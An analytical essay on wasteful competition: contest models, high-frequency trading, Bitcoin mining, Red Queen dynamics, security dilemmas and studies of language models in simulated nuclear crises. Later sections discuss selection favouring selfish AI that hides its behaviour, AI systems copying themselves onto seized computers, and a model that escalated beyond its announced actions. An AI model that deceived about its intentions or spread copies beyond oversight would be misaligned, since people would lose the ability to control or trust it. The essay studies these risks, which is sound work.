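A party that starts with less can end up with as much as its richer rival, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. If one party starts with 1.4 units and the other with 0.6, each puts 0.5 into arms, and they split the goods equally. The poorer party puts most of what it has into arms because it gains more from taking a share of its rival's goods than from producing its own.

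Being more productive can be a disadvantage. If two parties have equal resources but one is four times as productive, the more productive one gets only a third of the goods. It gives up more production for each weapon it builds, so it builds fewer. In Tullock's contest the more efficient company usually won, but its advantage there was in competing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that the disadvantage of being productive helps explain why, for much of history, kings and knights lived better than the people who produced the food.

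### The race for microseconds

Computers have competed in costly contests in financial markets for years. The same stock often trades on several exchanges. If its price rises on one, offers to sell at the old price remain open on the others for a moment. Fast traders race to accept those offers, while the traders who made them race to cancel. Everyone can see the same price change, so the profit goes to whoever's message the exchange processes first.

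Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts, and therefore the losers of each race. The researchers obtained the full record, which contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

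Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each of Britain's 100 largest listed stocks. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the exchange's computers processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived slightly later. The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of them lost money within a second. But races made up about a fifth of trading volume in these stocks, and the researchers estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

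The $5 billion is the prize, and the study doesn't measure how much firms spend on winning it. Firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables, custom hardware, space next to exchanges and on their roofs, and highly skilled staff. Six firms win 82 percent of the races. In Tullock's contest, six equal rivals would spend five sixths of the prize, or more than $4 billion a year. That is a rough guide, because spending would be lower if some firms were much better than others, and higher if a small advantage in speed nearly always decided the race.

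Trading firms have kept racing for speed even as their equipment has gotten faster. In about a decade, they went from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and even billionths. Computerized trading made markets cheaper to use, but most of that improvement came in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the race was much slower.

Other investors also pay for the race. Traders who make standing offers expect to lose money when they fail to cancel in time, so they charge everyone a little more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce this cost of trading by 17 percent.

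### Proof-of-work mining

Bitcoin mining works almost exactly like Tullock's raffle. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains how miners compete under a system called proof of work. Their computers try numbers until one, combined with a batch of recent transactions, produces a code that starts with enough zeros. The first miner to succeed adds the batch to a shared ledger and receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees. A miner's chance of winning is therefore its share of all guesses.

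More computing power doesn't produce more prizes. Every 2,016 batches, the software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners solve one every ten minutes on average. If all miners double their computing power, each guess becomes half as likely to succeed, and they receive the same number of coins as before.

So better machines have not reduced the electricity that miners use. In the year to June 2024, the machines became 24 percent more efficient, but electricity use grew 17 percent to 138 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. By December 2025 miners were using electricity at a rate of about 190 terawatt-hours a year, according to preliminary Cambridge figures in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). Tullock's model predicts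 steady spending only if the value of the prize is steady, and the value of a bitcoin changes constantly.

By late 2026 the prize for mining bitcoin was shrinking. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) compares two mining machines at the prices of December 6, assuming electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The newer machine brought in $5.14 a day and used $4.37 worth of electricity, or 85 percent of its revenue, before any spending on equipment, cooling or repairs. A week earlier, when revenue per unit of computing power had already hit a record low, electricity would have taken 62 percent. The older machine brought in $2.28 a day and used $3.31 worth of electricity, so its owner would have saved money by switching it off.

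Some miners had apparently done so already. In late November the network's computing power was 8 percent lower than a year earlier, its first annual decline since China banned mining in 2021, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026). Miners that leave make it easier for the rest to cover their costs, as boats do when they leave an unprofitable fishery.

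Mining protects the ledger, so it isn't pure waste. Anyone who wanted to rewrite past transactions would have to outcompute the other miners, and the more those miners spend, the harder that is. But the developers of Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency network, found a way to protect a ledger without the race. In September 2022 the network switched to proof of stake, which gives users the right to add transactions in proportion to the coins they deposit. Users who cheat can lose their deposits, so nobody needs to use electricity to prove commitment.

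Ethereum now uses 7.87 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026). In December 2025, Bitcoin was using electricity at about 24,000 times that rate. The Congressional Research Service cautions that proof of stake gives the most power to the largest holders. Some Ethereum miners moved to other networks that still used proof of work, which may have increased electricity use there.

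### Useful effort and better rules

Corchón argues that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidize a research race, because the race produces something valuable. Suppose two laboratories each spend 25 racing to develop the same drug. If one would have found it just as soon alone, the other's 25 was unnecessary. But if the losing laboratory publishes findings worth 30 to other researchers, the benefit exceeds the extra spending. Competition may also bring the drug to patients sooner or lead to a second, better one.

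Payments that only change hands, as most bribes do, aren't wasted. In medieval Spain, an association of migrant shepherds called the Mesta competed with farmers for the use of land and paid the crown large amounts of gold. Some historians blame Spain's decline on the crown's support for the shepherds. Corchón mentions a more favorable interpretation, that the shepherds outbid the farmers because the land was worth more to them. In either case, the gold went to the crown and wasn't lost. Similarly, a city can openly auction its taxi monopoly, so that companies' money goes into the public budget instead of lobbying.

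Some rules make small advantages less valuable. In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and carries them out together at a single price. A trader who is five millionths of a second faster than the others then rarely gains anything, so firms have to compete by offering better prices.

Spending caps can also help, but only if they are tight. In the two-company raffle for a prize of 100, each company wants to spend 25, so a cap of 30 changes nothing, while a cap of 10 cuts their total spending from 50 to 20. In the all-pay auction, even a cap of 60 doesn't reduce the expected total of 100, because both companies respond by bidding exactly 60 most of the time. A cap of 10 again reduces the total to 20. Whoever enforces a cap must be able to see every kind of spending that improves a company's chances. If a cap covers only advertising, companies can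 spend the savings on lobbyists.

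## Red Queen dynamics: escalation driven by selection

Companies that lobby for a monopoly choose how much to spend, so a cap or a truce can change what they do. Competition among trees escalates without any such choice, because trees that compete less leave fewer descendants. This kind of escalation is called a Red Queen dynamic, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

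### A constant risk of extinction

The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the name for a hypothesis he published in 1973. Several journals, including *Nature*, had rejected the paper, so he founded a journal and published it there (Solé 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*). According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2017), he had wanted to show that groups of organisms become more likely to die out as they age. He found that they don't. His data covered the lifespans of 25,000 groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*.

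Take 1,000 species of a similar kind, each with an even chance of dying out in any two million years. After two million years 500 remain, after four million 250, and after six million 125. The survivors are no safer than they were at the start. In general, if N₀ species start out and the extinction rate is λ, the number left after a time t is

N₀e^(−λt),

and half of them disappear every (ln 2)/λ years. Individual animals rarely follow this pattern, because their risk of death changes with age. Van Valen, in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, limits the claim to groups whose members live in similar ways, and each group has its own rate.

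This is puzzling because natural selection should make a lineage better adapted over time, and therefore safer. Van Valen proposed that other species make up much of a species' environment, and they are adapting too. If a predator becomes faster, its prey are worse off until they become faster or harder to see. He described a game in which "no species can ever win" and new adversaries replace the losers.

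Biologists have since changed the hypothesis somewhat. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out that Van Valen was writing about extinction in the fossil record, while later researchers applied the idea to evolution within populations. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet on average become no fitter.

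The extinction pattern has held up in some groups but not in others. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested it on fossil mammals species by species and found that it fits the six largest orders well. But in sharks and rays, University of Zurich researchers found that a species about four million years old was more likely to die out than one that had lasted 20 million (reported in Nautilus, *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do with a Species’ Extinction?*, 2025).

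Even where the pattern holds, it doesn't prove Van Valen's explanation. Droughts and volcanic eruptions that killed old and young species alike would also produce a constant extinction rate. Solé describes the rival Court Jester model, in which unpredictable changes in the physical environment drive most extinctions. Competition between species may matter more over short periods, and climate and geology over long ones. The better evidence for the Red Queen comes from experiments and studies of living organisms, such as a water flea and the bacterium that infects it. The bacterium adapts to the most common type of flea, which gives rarer types an advantage until they become common.

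None of this measures waste, because a species could keep pace with its enemies using little of its energy or most of it.

### Arms races and tall trees

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how such costs can build up. An adaptation in one lineage changes which members of another survive. When predators evolve sharper eyesight, for example, their prey evolve better camouflage, so predators with still sharper eyesight do best, and the escalation continues.

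The two sides don't always have the same amount at stake. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, but a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so rabbits may evolve faster. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. They also describe several ways a race can turn out. One side may drive the other to extinction or reach the best design available to it. Both may settle into an arrangement that suits them, as flowers and bees have, or the race may cycle forever.

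They don't claim that most evolution is an arms race. They even doubt that species competing for the same thing often escalate against each other, because such species tend to evolve different ways of living. In their view, races between similar competitors matter mostly within a species, for example among males competing for mates.

Forest trees are the clearest example of growth that uses up resources only to keep pace with rivals. Dawkins writes in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009) that if all the trees in a forest could agree to stop at 10 feet, every one of them would benefit by saving wood and energy.

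A simple model shows how competition for light makes trees much taller. Each tree gets 100 units of energy from light if all are equally tall. For every meter a tree rises above its neighbors, it takes 4 more units from them, and a trunk of h meters uses h²/10 units. In a forest 3 meters tall, each tree uses 0.9 units on its trunk and has 99.1 left for leaves and seeds. A tree that grows to 4 meters has 104 − 1.6 = 102.4 left, so it produces more seeds than the others and its descendants spread. But once every tree is 4 meters tall, none gets extra light, and each has only 98.4 left.

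The same thing happens with each further meter until the forest is 20 meters tall, when growing another meter would take over 4. Each tree then uses 40 for its trunk and has 60 left. A tree that stayed at 3 meters in this forest would have only 31.1, about half as much as its neighbors.

These trees end up worse off when trunks take fewer resources to grow. If a trunk of a given height takes half as much (h²/20), the forest grows to 40 meters, and each tree uses 80 units and has 20 left. In Tullock's raffle, better lobbyists left total spending unchanged. Here the total doubles, because the trees grow twice as tall. Doubling the height quadruples the resources a trunk needs, and halving the requirement at each height reduces that to twice the original amount.

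Height is partly useful in real forests, since a deep canopy can catch light that a low, flat one would reflect. Still, *Plant height and evolutionary games* (Falster and Westoby, 2003) concludes that the structure of the world's vegetation is inefficient for plant growth and results from arms races of this kind.

Plants also compete underground. *Competitive games among plants*, from the University of Texas, describes an experiment in which Gersani and colleagues (2001) grew soybeans in either separate or shared pots, with the same resources per plant. The plants that shared a pot used more of their resources to compete, growing more fine roots and fewer seeds.

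### When restraint disappears

In a Red Queen dynamic, selection drives escalation, so no competitor has to foresee it, want it or even notice it. Taller trees, for example, replace shorter ones. Firms can be subject to both choice and selection. Managers choose what to spend and can decide to stay out of a contest, but a firm that spends too little may go bankrupt whatever its managers intended.

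*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: competitors must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Even when all three hold, restraint disappears only if nothing protects the less competitive kinds.

Even a small advantage in copying lets unrestrained programs take over if selection runs long enough. Suppose 99 of every 100 programs are restrained and leave one copy each per round, while the other is unrestrained and its kind leaves an average of 1.1 copies each. The unrestrained kind becomes the majority after 49 rounds and exceeds 99 percent after 100. Robin Hanson has applied similar reasoning to space colonists, arguing that those who save resources may fall behind those who burn them to expand.

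Protection can stop this replacement. Short varieties of wheat and rice would lose to taller plants in the wild, but they thrive in fields because breeders and farmers decide which plants reproduce. *Wheat and rice fields are “forests of friendship”* compares these fields to the forest in which trees agree to stay short.

### Programs that fight inside a computer

Researchers have produced Red Queen dynamics in software. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, programs that copied themselves shared one computer memory and competed for space and processor time. Parasites that nobody had designed soon appeared. They lacked complete copying instructions of their own and reproduced by running their neighbors' instructions.

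A later system, Avida, gave each program a private part of the memory and gave programs extra processor time for solving logic problems. Programs evolved that could solve complex logic problems. Selection operated in both systems, but in Avida useful work helped a program spread.

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write programs called warriors that attack each other directly. The warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns carrying out instructions, and the last one running wins. The game doesn't separate programs from data, so a warrior can crash its opponent by writing a fatal instruction where the opponent will run it. Some warriors scatter these instructions throughout the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for opponents before attacking.

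*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026) reported an experiment in which a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. Each round was a search for a warrior that did well against all the previous rounds' winners. A simulator tested the model's warriors, and the search kept the best one of each behavioral type so that it didn't settle on one approach too early. The winner then joined the opponents for the next round.

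The score rewards warriors for surviving and for destroying others. A battle between two warriors is worth two points, spread evenly over its duration and shared by the warriors still running. A warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points, and the opponent gets 0.5.

As a baseline, the researchers ran single rounds against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the specialists this produced beat or tied 283 of the 294. But the average specialist beat or tied only about 28 percent, because most were effective mainly against the opponent they had evolved to beat. The search still helped a lot, since warriors that the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7 percent of the human-written ones on average.

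The researchers then ran 96 races over many rounds and tested the winners against human-written warriors they had not faced. On average, later winners beat or tied more of these warriors than earlier winners did. One warrior from the experiments beat 80 percent of human-written warriors outright. Races with different starting points also produced increasingly similar behavior, although the code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by comparing many races.

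When each new warrior had to beat only the latest winner, the races often cycled, as in rock-paper-scissors. Testing each new warrior against up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of cycles by 77 percent.

The race is less like evolution than its name suggests, because the older warriors never change and so can't adapt to a newcomer the way a prey species can adapt to a faster predator. As the number of opponents grows, each new one makes less difference to the next round, so warriors' behavior should change more slowly in later rounds.

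The experiment also doesn't measure how much effort the race wastes. The warriors only fight, so they have no other work to neglect, and as long as at least one survives, the points in a battle add up to the same total however they fight. Measuring waste would require programs that also do useful work, and a record of how much they complete as the race goes on.

### Would selection favor selfish AI?

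Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that selection will then favor selfish ones. An AI system is selfish in this sense if its behavior helps it spread at people's expense, whatever its motives. Systems that take over people's jobs often count as selfish, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also includes systems that help people build AI that is more intelligent but that they understand less well.

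The first premise is that many different AI systems will exist. Armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI, and groups of specialized systems often do better than a single one. The second premise is that new systems will resemble older ones. Developers modify earlier versions, and even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked. People can also imitate a successful assistant without copying its code.

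The third premise is that some kinds of AI system will spread faster than others. A system is more likely to spread if it is useful, but also if it only seems useful, is hard to switch off, or acquires resources.

These three premises are plausible, but they show only that selection will occur. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, meet the same conditions. Microsoft promoted Internet Explorer by making it hard to avoid, but people eventually abandoned it for browsers that worked better. In that case, selection mostly gave users what they wanted.

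The argument therefore depends heavily on a fourth premise, that restraint is a handicap. Hendrycks compares an AI system that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second has all the first's options and more, so it should usually do better. This assumes that people rarely catch it. If lawbreaking systems leave 10 percent more copies each round than law-abiding ones, they still lose ground when people find and withdraw more than one in eleven of them. But selection would also favor systems that hide their behavior well, so lawbreaking systems would become harder to find over time.

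The last premise is that competition will overwhelm developers' precautions. If one company builds an AI system that is considerate of people, a less careful rival can build one that outcompetes it. Hendrycks points out that developers have already traded some safety for performance. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they understand much less about how today's more capable systems work. This shows that competition can erode a safety property, but it is weaker evidence that competition favors selfishness, because customers may not mind a system that is hard to inspect but have an immediate reason to reject one that cheats them.

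Hendrycks adds that arms races would waste AI systems' resources as well as harm people. The amount wasted would depend on which traits spread. If every assistant becomes more accurate to keep up with its rivals, users benefit even though no assistant gains an advantage, but the effort is wasted if assistants instead become better at seeming more accurate than the others.

One reply is that developers select AI systems deliberately, as breeders select wheat, and can reject a system that deceives its users even if it would spread well. Hendrycks answers that developers compete too, so a developer who selects for restraint may lose to one who doesn't. Farmers also compete, but short wheat produces more grain, so a farmer who plants it gains from the restraint. An AI system's customers likewise have a reason to reject one that wastes their money, but much less reason to reject one that benefits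 them by harming strangers. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could limit competition between developers and stop selection from taking over.

Another reply is that a restrained AI system could have restrained copies indefinitely. Errors in copying genes give evolution new variants to work with, but a computer can copy an AI system perfectly, as Hendrycks acknowledges.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to justify the three conditions, shows how far this reply goes. Let z be 1 for an unrestrained system and 0 for a restrained one, and let w be the number of copies it leaves. From one round to the next, the unrestrained share changes by

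Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies and Δz is the average difference between a system's copies and the original. The first term measures whether unrestrained systems leave more copies. The second measures changes during copying, whether accidental or deliberate.

Perfect copying eliminates changes caused by copying errors, but it doesn't stop selection. If half the systems are unrestrained and leave 1.1 copies each, while the restrained ones leave 1, the unrestrained share rises from 50 to 52.4 percent in one round, even with no copying errors. Perfect copying preserves restraint in the whole population only if every system starts out restrained and nobody introduces a different kind. Otherwise, it preserves selfish traits just as faithfully. Developers also change AI systems on purpose, and a system that learns during use can change after it is copied.

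In a January 2026 blog post, Beren worries that AI systems that start out aligned could drift as they learn from each other, since almost any random change in their values would move those values away from human ones. The post also gives reasons for hope. If many systems have similar power, developers can learn from the failures of early ones and improve later ones. An aligned majority could also keep a few dangerous systems in check, much as societies do with criminals, if attacking isn't much easier than defending. Such a majority would protect restrained AI systems as farmers protect short wheat.

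## Security dilemmas: arming out of fear

States often arm because they fear their neighbors. Even two states that want only to be left alone can end up in an arms race, because neither knows for certain what the other wants, and weapons bought for protection can also be used to attack.

The political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). It arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, the buildup continues in what Herz called a "vicious circle."

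Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that people can usually protect their homes without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on the windows. States find this harder. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also cut off other countries' trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat and often overlooked that their own fleet already threatened German trade.

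The rivals in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model arm to win a larger share of the goods. Two states in a security dilemma may want nothing the other has, but they still pay for weapons, even if they never fight.

### The stag hunt

Jervis explains the problem with a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and all of them would rather eat stag than rabbit. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. So a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave has a reason to leave too.

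Suppose two states each choose whether to arm or hold back. The table compares a stag hunt with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming no matter what the other does.

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| One arms alone | 3 for the armed state, 0 for the other | 5 for the armed state, 0 for the other |
| Both arm | 2 each | 2 each |

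In the stag hunt, a state that arms alone is safe but has paid for weapons it didn't need, so it would rather have held back. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, while arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. If a state thinks the other is 60 percent likely to hold back, holding back is worth 2.4 and arming is worth 2.6, so it will arm even though it wants peace and thinks the other state probably does too.

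Mutual arming and mutual restraint are both equilibria, because each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Reassurance can therefore move them from arming to restraint, which is the better outcome.

Reassurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A state that is certain its neighbor will hold back still prefers to arm, because it gets 5 by arming and 4 by holding back. The tug-of-war with a prize of 300 works the same way if each machine must either idle or burn all its fuel. Jervis notes that repeating the game indefinitely makes it more like a stag hunt, because each side then has a reason to cooperate as long as the other does. The fishers in Cave's model hold back for the same reason.

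Small doubts can add up to an arms race. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its neighbor is an aggressor who will arm in any case. If a peaceful neighbor would never arm, the chance of restraint is 80 percent, which is enough for the state to hold back too. But if the state thinks a peaceful neighbor would arm out of fear 20 percent of the time, the chance of restraint falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which is slightly too low.

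Doubts also add up across rivals. If one armed rival is enough to endanger everyone else, a state has to trust all the others. If it is 90 percent sure that each of three rivals will hold back from arming, and their choices are independent, it can be only 73 percent sure that all three will. With four rivals that falls to 66 percent, which is low enough that the state arms.

Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors, so even a neighbor that is fully trusted today may become hostile later. An AI system's developer could likewise retrain it, and a rival that trusted the old version would have to decide whether to trust the new one.

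Some people never consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but didn't mention the possibility that neither would. It concluded that Britain should build, since otherwise Russia might gain an advantage.

Fear doesn't explain every arms buildup, though, and a policy that calms a frightened state can encourage an aggressive one. In the 1930s the British were predisposed to see Hitler as a leader with limited, legitimate grievances, and Jervis argues that their conciliatory policy helped destroy Europe.

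### How much a mistake costs

How much a state must trust its neighbor before holding back pays off depends heavily on what happens if it is caught unarmed. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, the state would do better to hold back whenever it was more than 50 percent sure that its neighbor would also hold back. If the outcome were worth −4, it would need to be more than 86 percent sure.

Jervis illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbors on all sides and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs before trouble reached it. This made those countries less secure.

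Two features of military technology also matter a great deal in Jervis's account. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. Suppose one state spends an extra 100 on weapons. If defending is easier, its rival might restore its own safety by spending 50. The first state then needs only 25 more, and the buildup stops once the two have together spent about 200. But if attacking is easier, and each needs to spend 110 for every 100 the other spends, the responses grow from 100 to 110 to 121, and the race continues until one of them runs out of money.

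The same balance affects whether a crisis leads to war. When striking first brings a large advantage, even a state that wants peace may attack because it expects to be attacked. A mistaken belief in that advantage can also lead to war. In 1914 European leaders believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's preparations and win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

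The other feature Jervis identifies is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a state that builds only forts gains safety without threatening its neighbors. It also shows them that it is peaceful, and it gets a warning if they start building offensive weapons. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

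Combining the two features gives four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | The most dangerous case: peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | Peaceful states alarm each other somewhat, but all can be fairly safe. Most of history is like this. |
| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | Peaceful states can identify each other, but aggression may succeed. | The safest case: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

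Nobody can defend a city against a large nuclear attack, but attacking makes no sense if the victim can still destroy the attacker. Jervis therefore treats secure retaliation as equivalent to a strong defense. Missiles on submarines are especially reassuring because they are hard to find and aren't the main weapon for attacking other submarines, so each side can add more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

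### Fast systems that can copy themselves

Jervis wrote about armies and missiles, so extending his argument to AI systems is partly guesswork. The argument applies only if the systems have something to protect. A system that pursues a goal over a long period usually does, because it can't reach the goal if a rival disables it. Governments and companies that rely on AI systems may also fear their rivals' systems.

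Speed matters mainly when attacks and responses speed up unequally. If both become a thousand times faster, a defender has as much time as before relative to what it needs. But if a system can attack within seconds and its target must wait for a person to approve a response, the target may lose before the approval comes. Its owners would then be tempted to let it respond without approval, and a false alarm could start a fight that no person chose.

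Copying can make a system much harder to destroy. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of disabling any given copy. A single copy survives 10 percent of the time, but if there are 20 copies and the attack succeeds or fails on each independently, at least one survives 88 percent of the time. A system with many backups could more safely wait and see, much like a country with missiles on submarines. However, identical copies have identical flaws, so an attack that works on one may work on all. A surviving copy also needs a computer to run on.

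Copying helps attackers too. An invading army usually weakens as it advances, because its supply lines grow longer and it has to leave troops behind. But an AI system that takes over a computer could run another copy of itself there and use that copy to take over more computers, so each success would make the next one easier. Whether copying favors attack or defense depends on whether it is easier to seize a rival's computers or to keep backups out of a rival's reach.

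It would also be hard to tell whether a system was preparing to defend itself or to attack. A system that hides copies of itself around the world may be doing so only to survive, but its rivals would see it spreading into places they can't monitor. Extra processors can run defensive software or an attack. Searching for software flaws also helps with both, although what the system does with the flaws it finds may reveal its intentions. Publishing a flaw so that everyone can fix it makes others safer, whereas keeping it secret preserves the chance of a surprise attack. Jervis observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

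AI rivals could therefore face the most dangerous of the four situations, but this isn't inevitable. An advantage for the attacker seems easier to avoid than the difficulty of telling attack from defense, because so many resources can be used for either. If secure backups are easy to maintain, rivals would still alarm each other but have little reason to strike first.

### Language models in simulated crises

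In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues tested five language models by having each one control eight rival imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 types of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the whole simulation, and the countries tended to build up arms.

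In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) placed models in longer and more detailed crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced, played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

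The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight that involved concessions or withdrawal. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, in about 7 percent of choices. Payne counts this as a return to the status quo, although it could also be called a withdrawal.

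In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached or exceeded the level of a limited nuclear strike. That count includes threats against cities, which the scale ranks above limited strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. The other two times, the simulation's random accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum.

Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after an action at the nuclear level, which includes threats and signals. Models also had reason to distrust each other's announcements. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but at the middle levels of escalation, which include nuclear threats, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time.

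These results resemble a security dilemma, and some of the models described one in their reasoning. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking each other's defensive preparations for a coming attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it recognized a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply, reasoning that backing down would encourage rivals everywhere.

The rules of the game explain part of this behavior. Each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a side won outright once it was far enough ahead. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the states couldn't both do well by holding back, as they could in a stag hunt. A state that made a concession usually lost territory and got nothing in return.

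The scenarios also pushed models toward escalation. In one, each side read that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction." Another included a warning that appearing weak would cause allies to defect. In Jervis's terms, these instructions made the harm from being caught unarmed enormous.

These rules didn't determine the outcome, however. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of nuclear attacks on cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in the same scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Two restrained players could therefore avoid a spiral even under these rules. But GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against other models, because its opponents learned that they could safely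 escalate against it.

### When the framing changes

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. In games that could run for 40 turns, the most aggressive step it typically took was to move nuclear weapons closer to the front. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it typically went at least as far as threatening nuclear attacks on cities, and it won six of its eight games. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, someone who had watched only the longer games would have badly underestimated how far the model would escalate.

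Instructions can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, which had received little safety training. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37 under the original instructions. Asking the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its word choice less random cut the score to 3.33. A short summary of research on escalation had little effect.

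Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result does show that a model's escalation can change with its instructions. But the average score still rose to 6.5 by the last day, compared with 11.1 under the original instructions, and the researchers didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. More importantly for the security dilemma, all eight countries received the same calming instruction, so the experiment didn't test whether a state that holds back is safe among others that don't.

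Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear power whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory. When the model's side was certain to win without one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five other models recommended strikes in most runs in every language.

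Telling Claude Sonnet to write all its reasoning in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent. When it was given the same English prompt but told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, though the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but the experiment can't confirm this.

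The opponent in Touchent's scenario is defenseless, so the experiment measures whether a model will exploit an advantage, as in a prisoner's dilemma, rather than whether it will arm out of fear. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was a move in an academic board game.

### Asking many times

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used short questions instead of a running game. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, each in versions with different countries and wording. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

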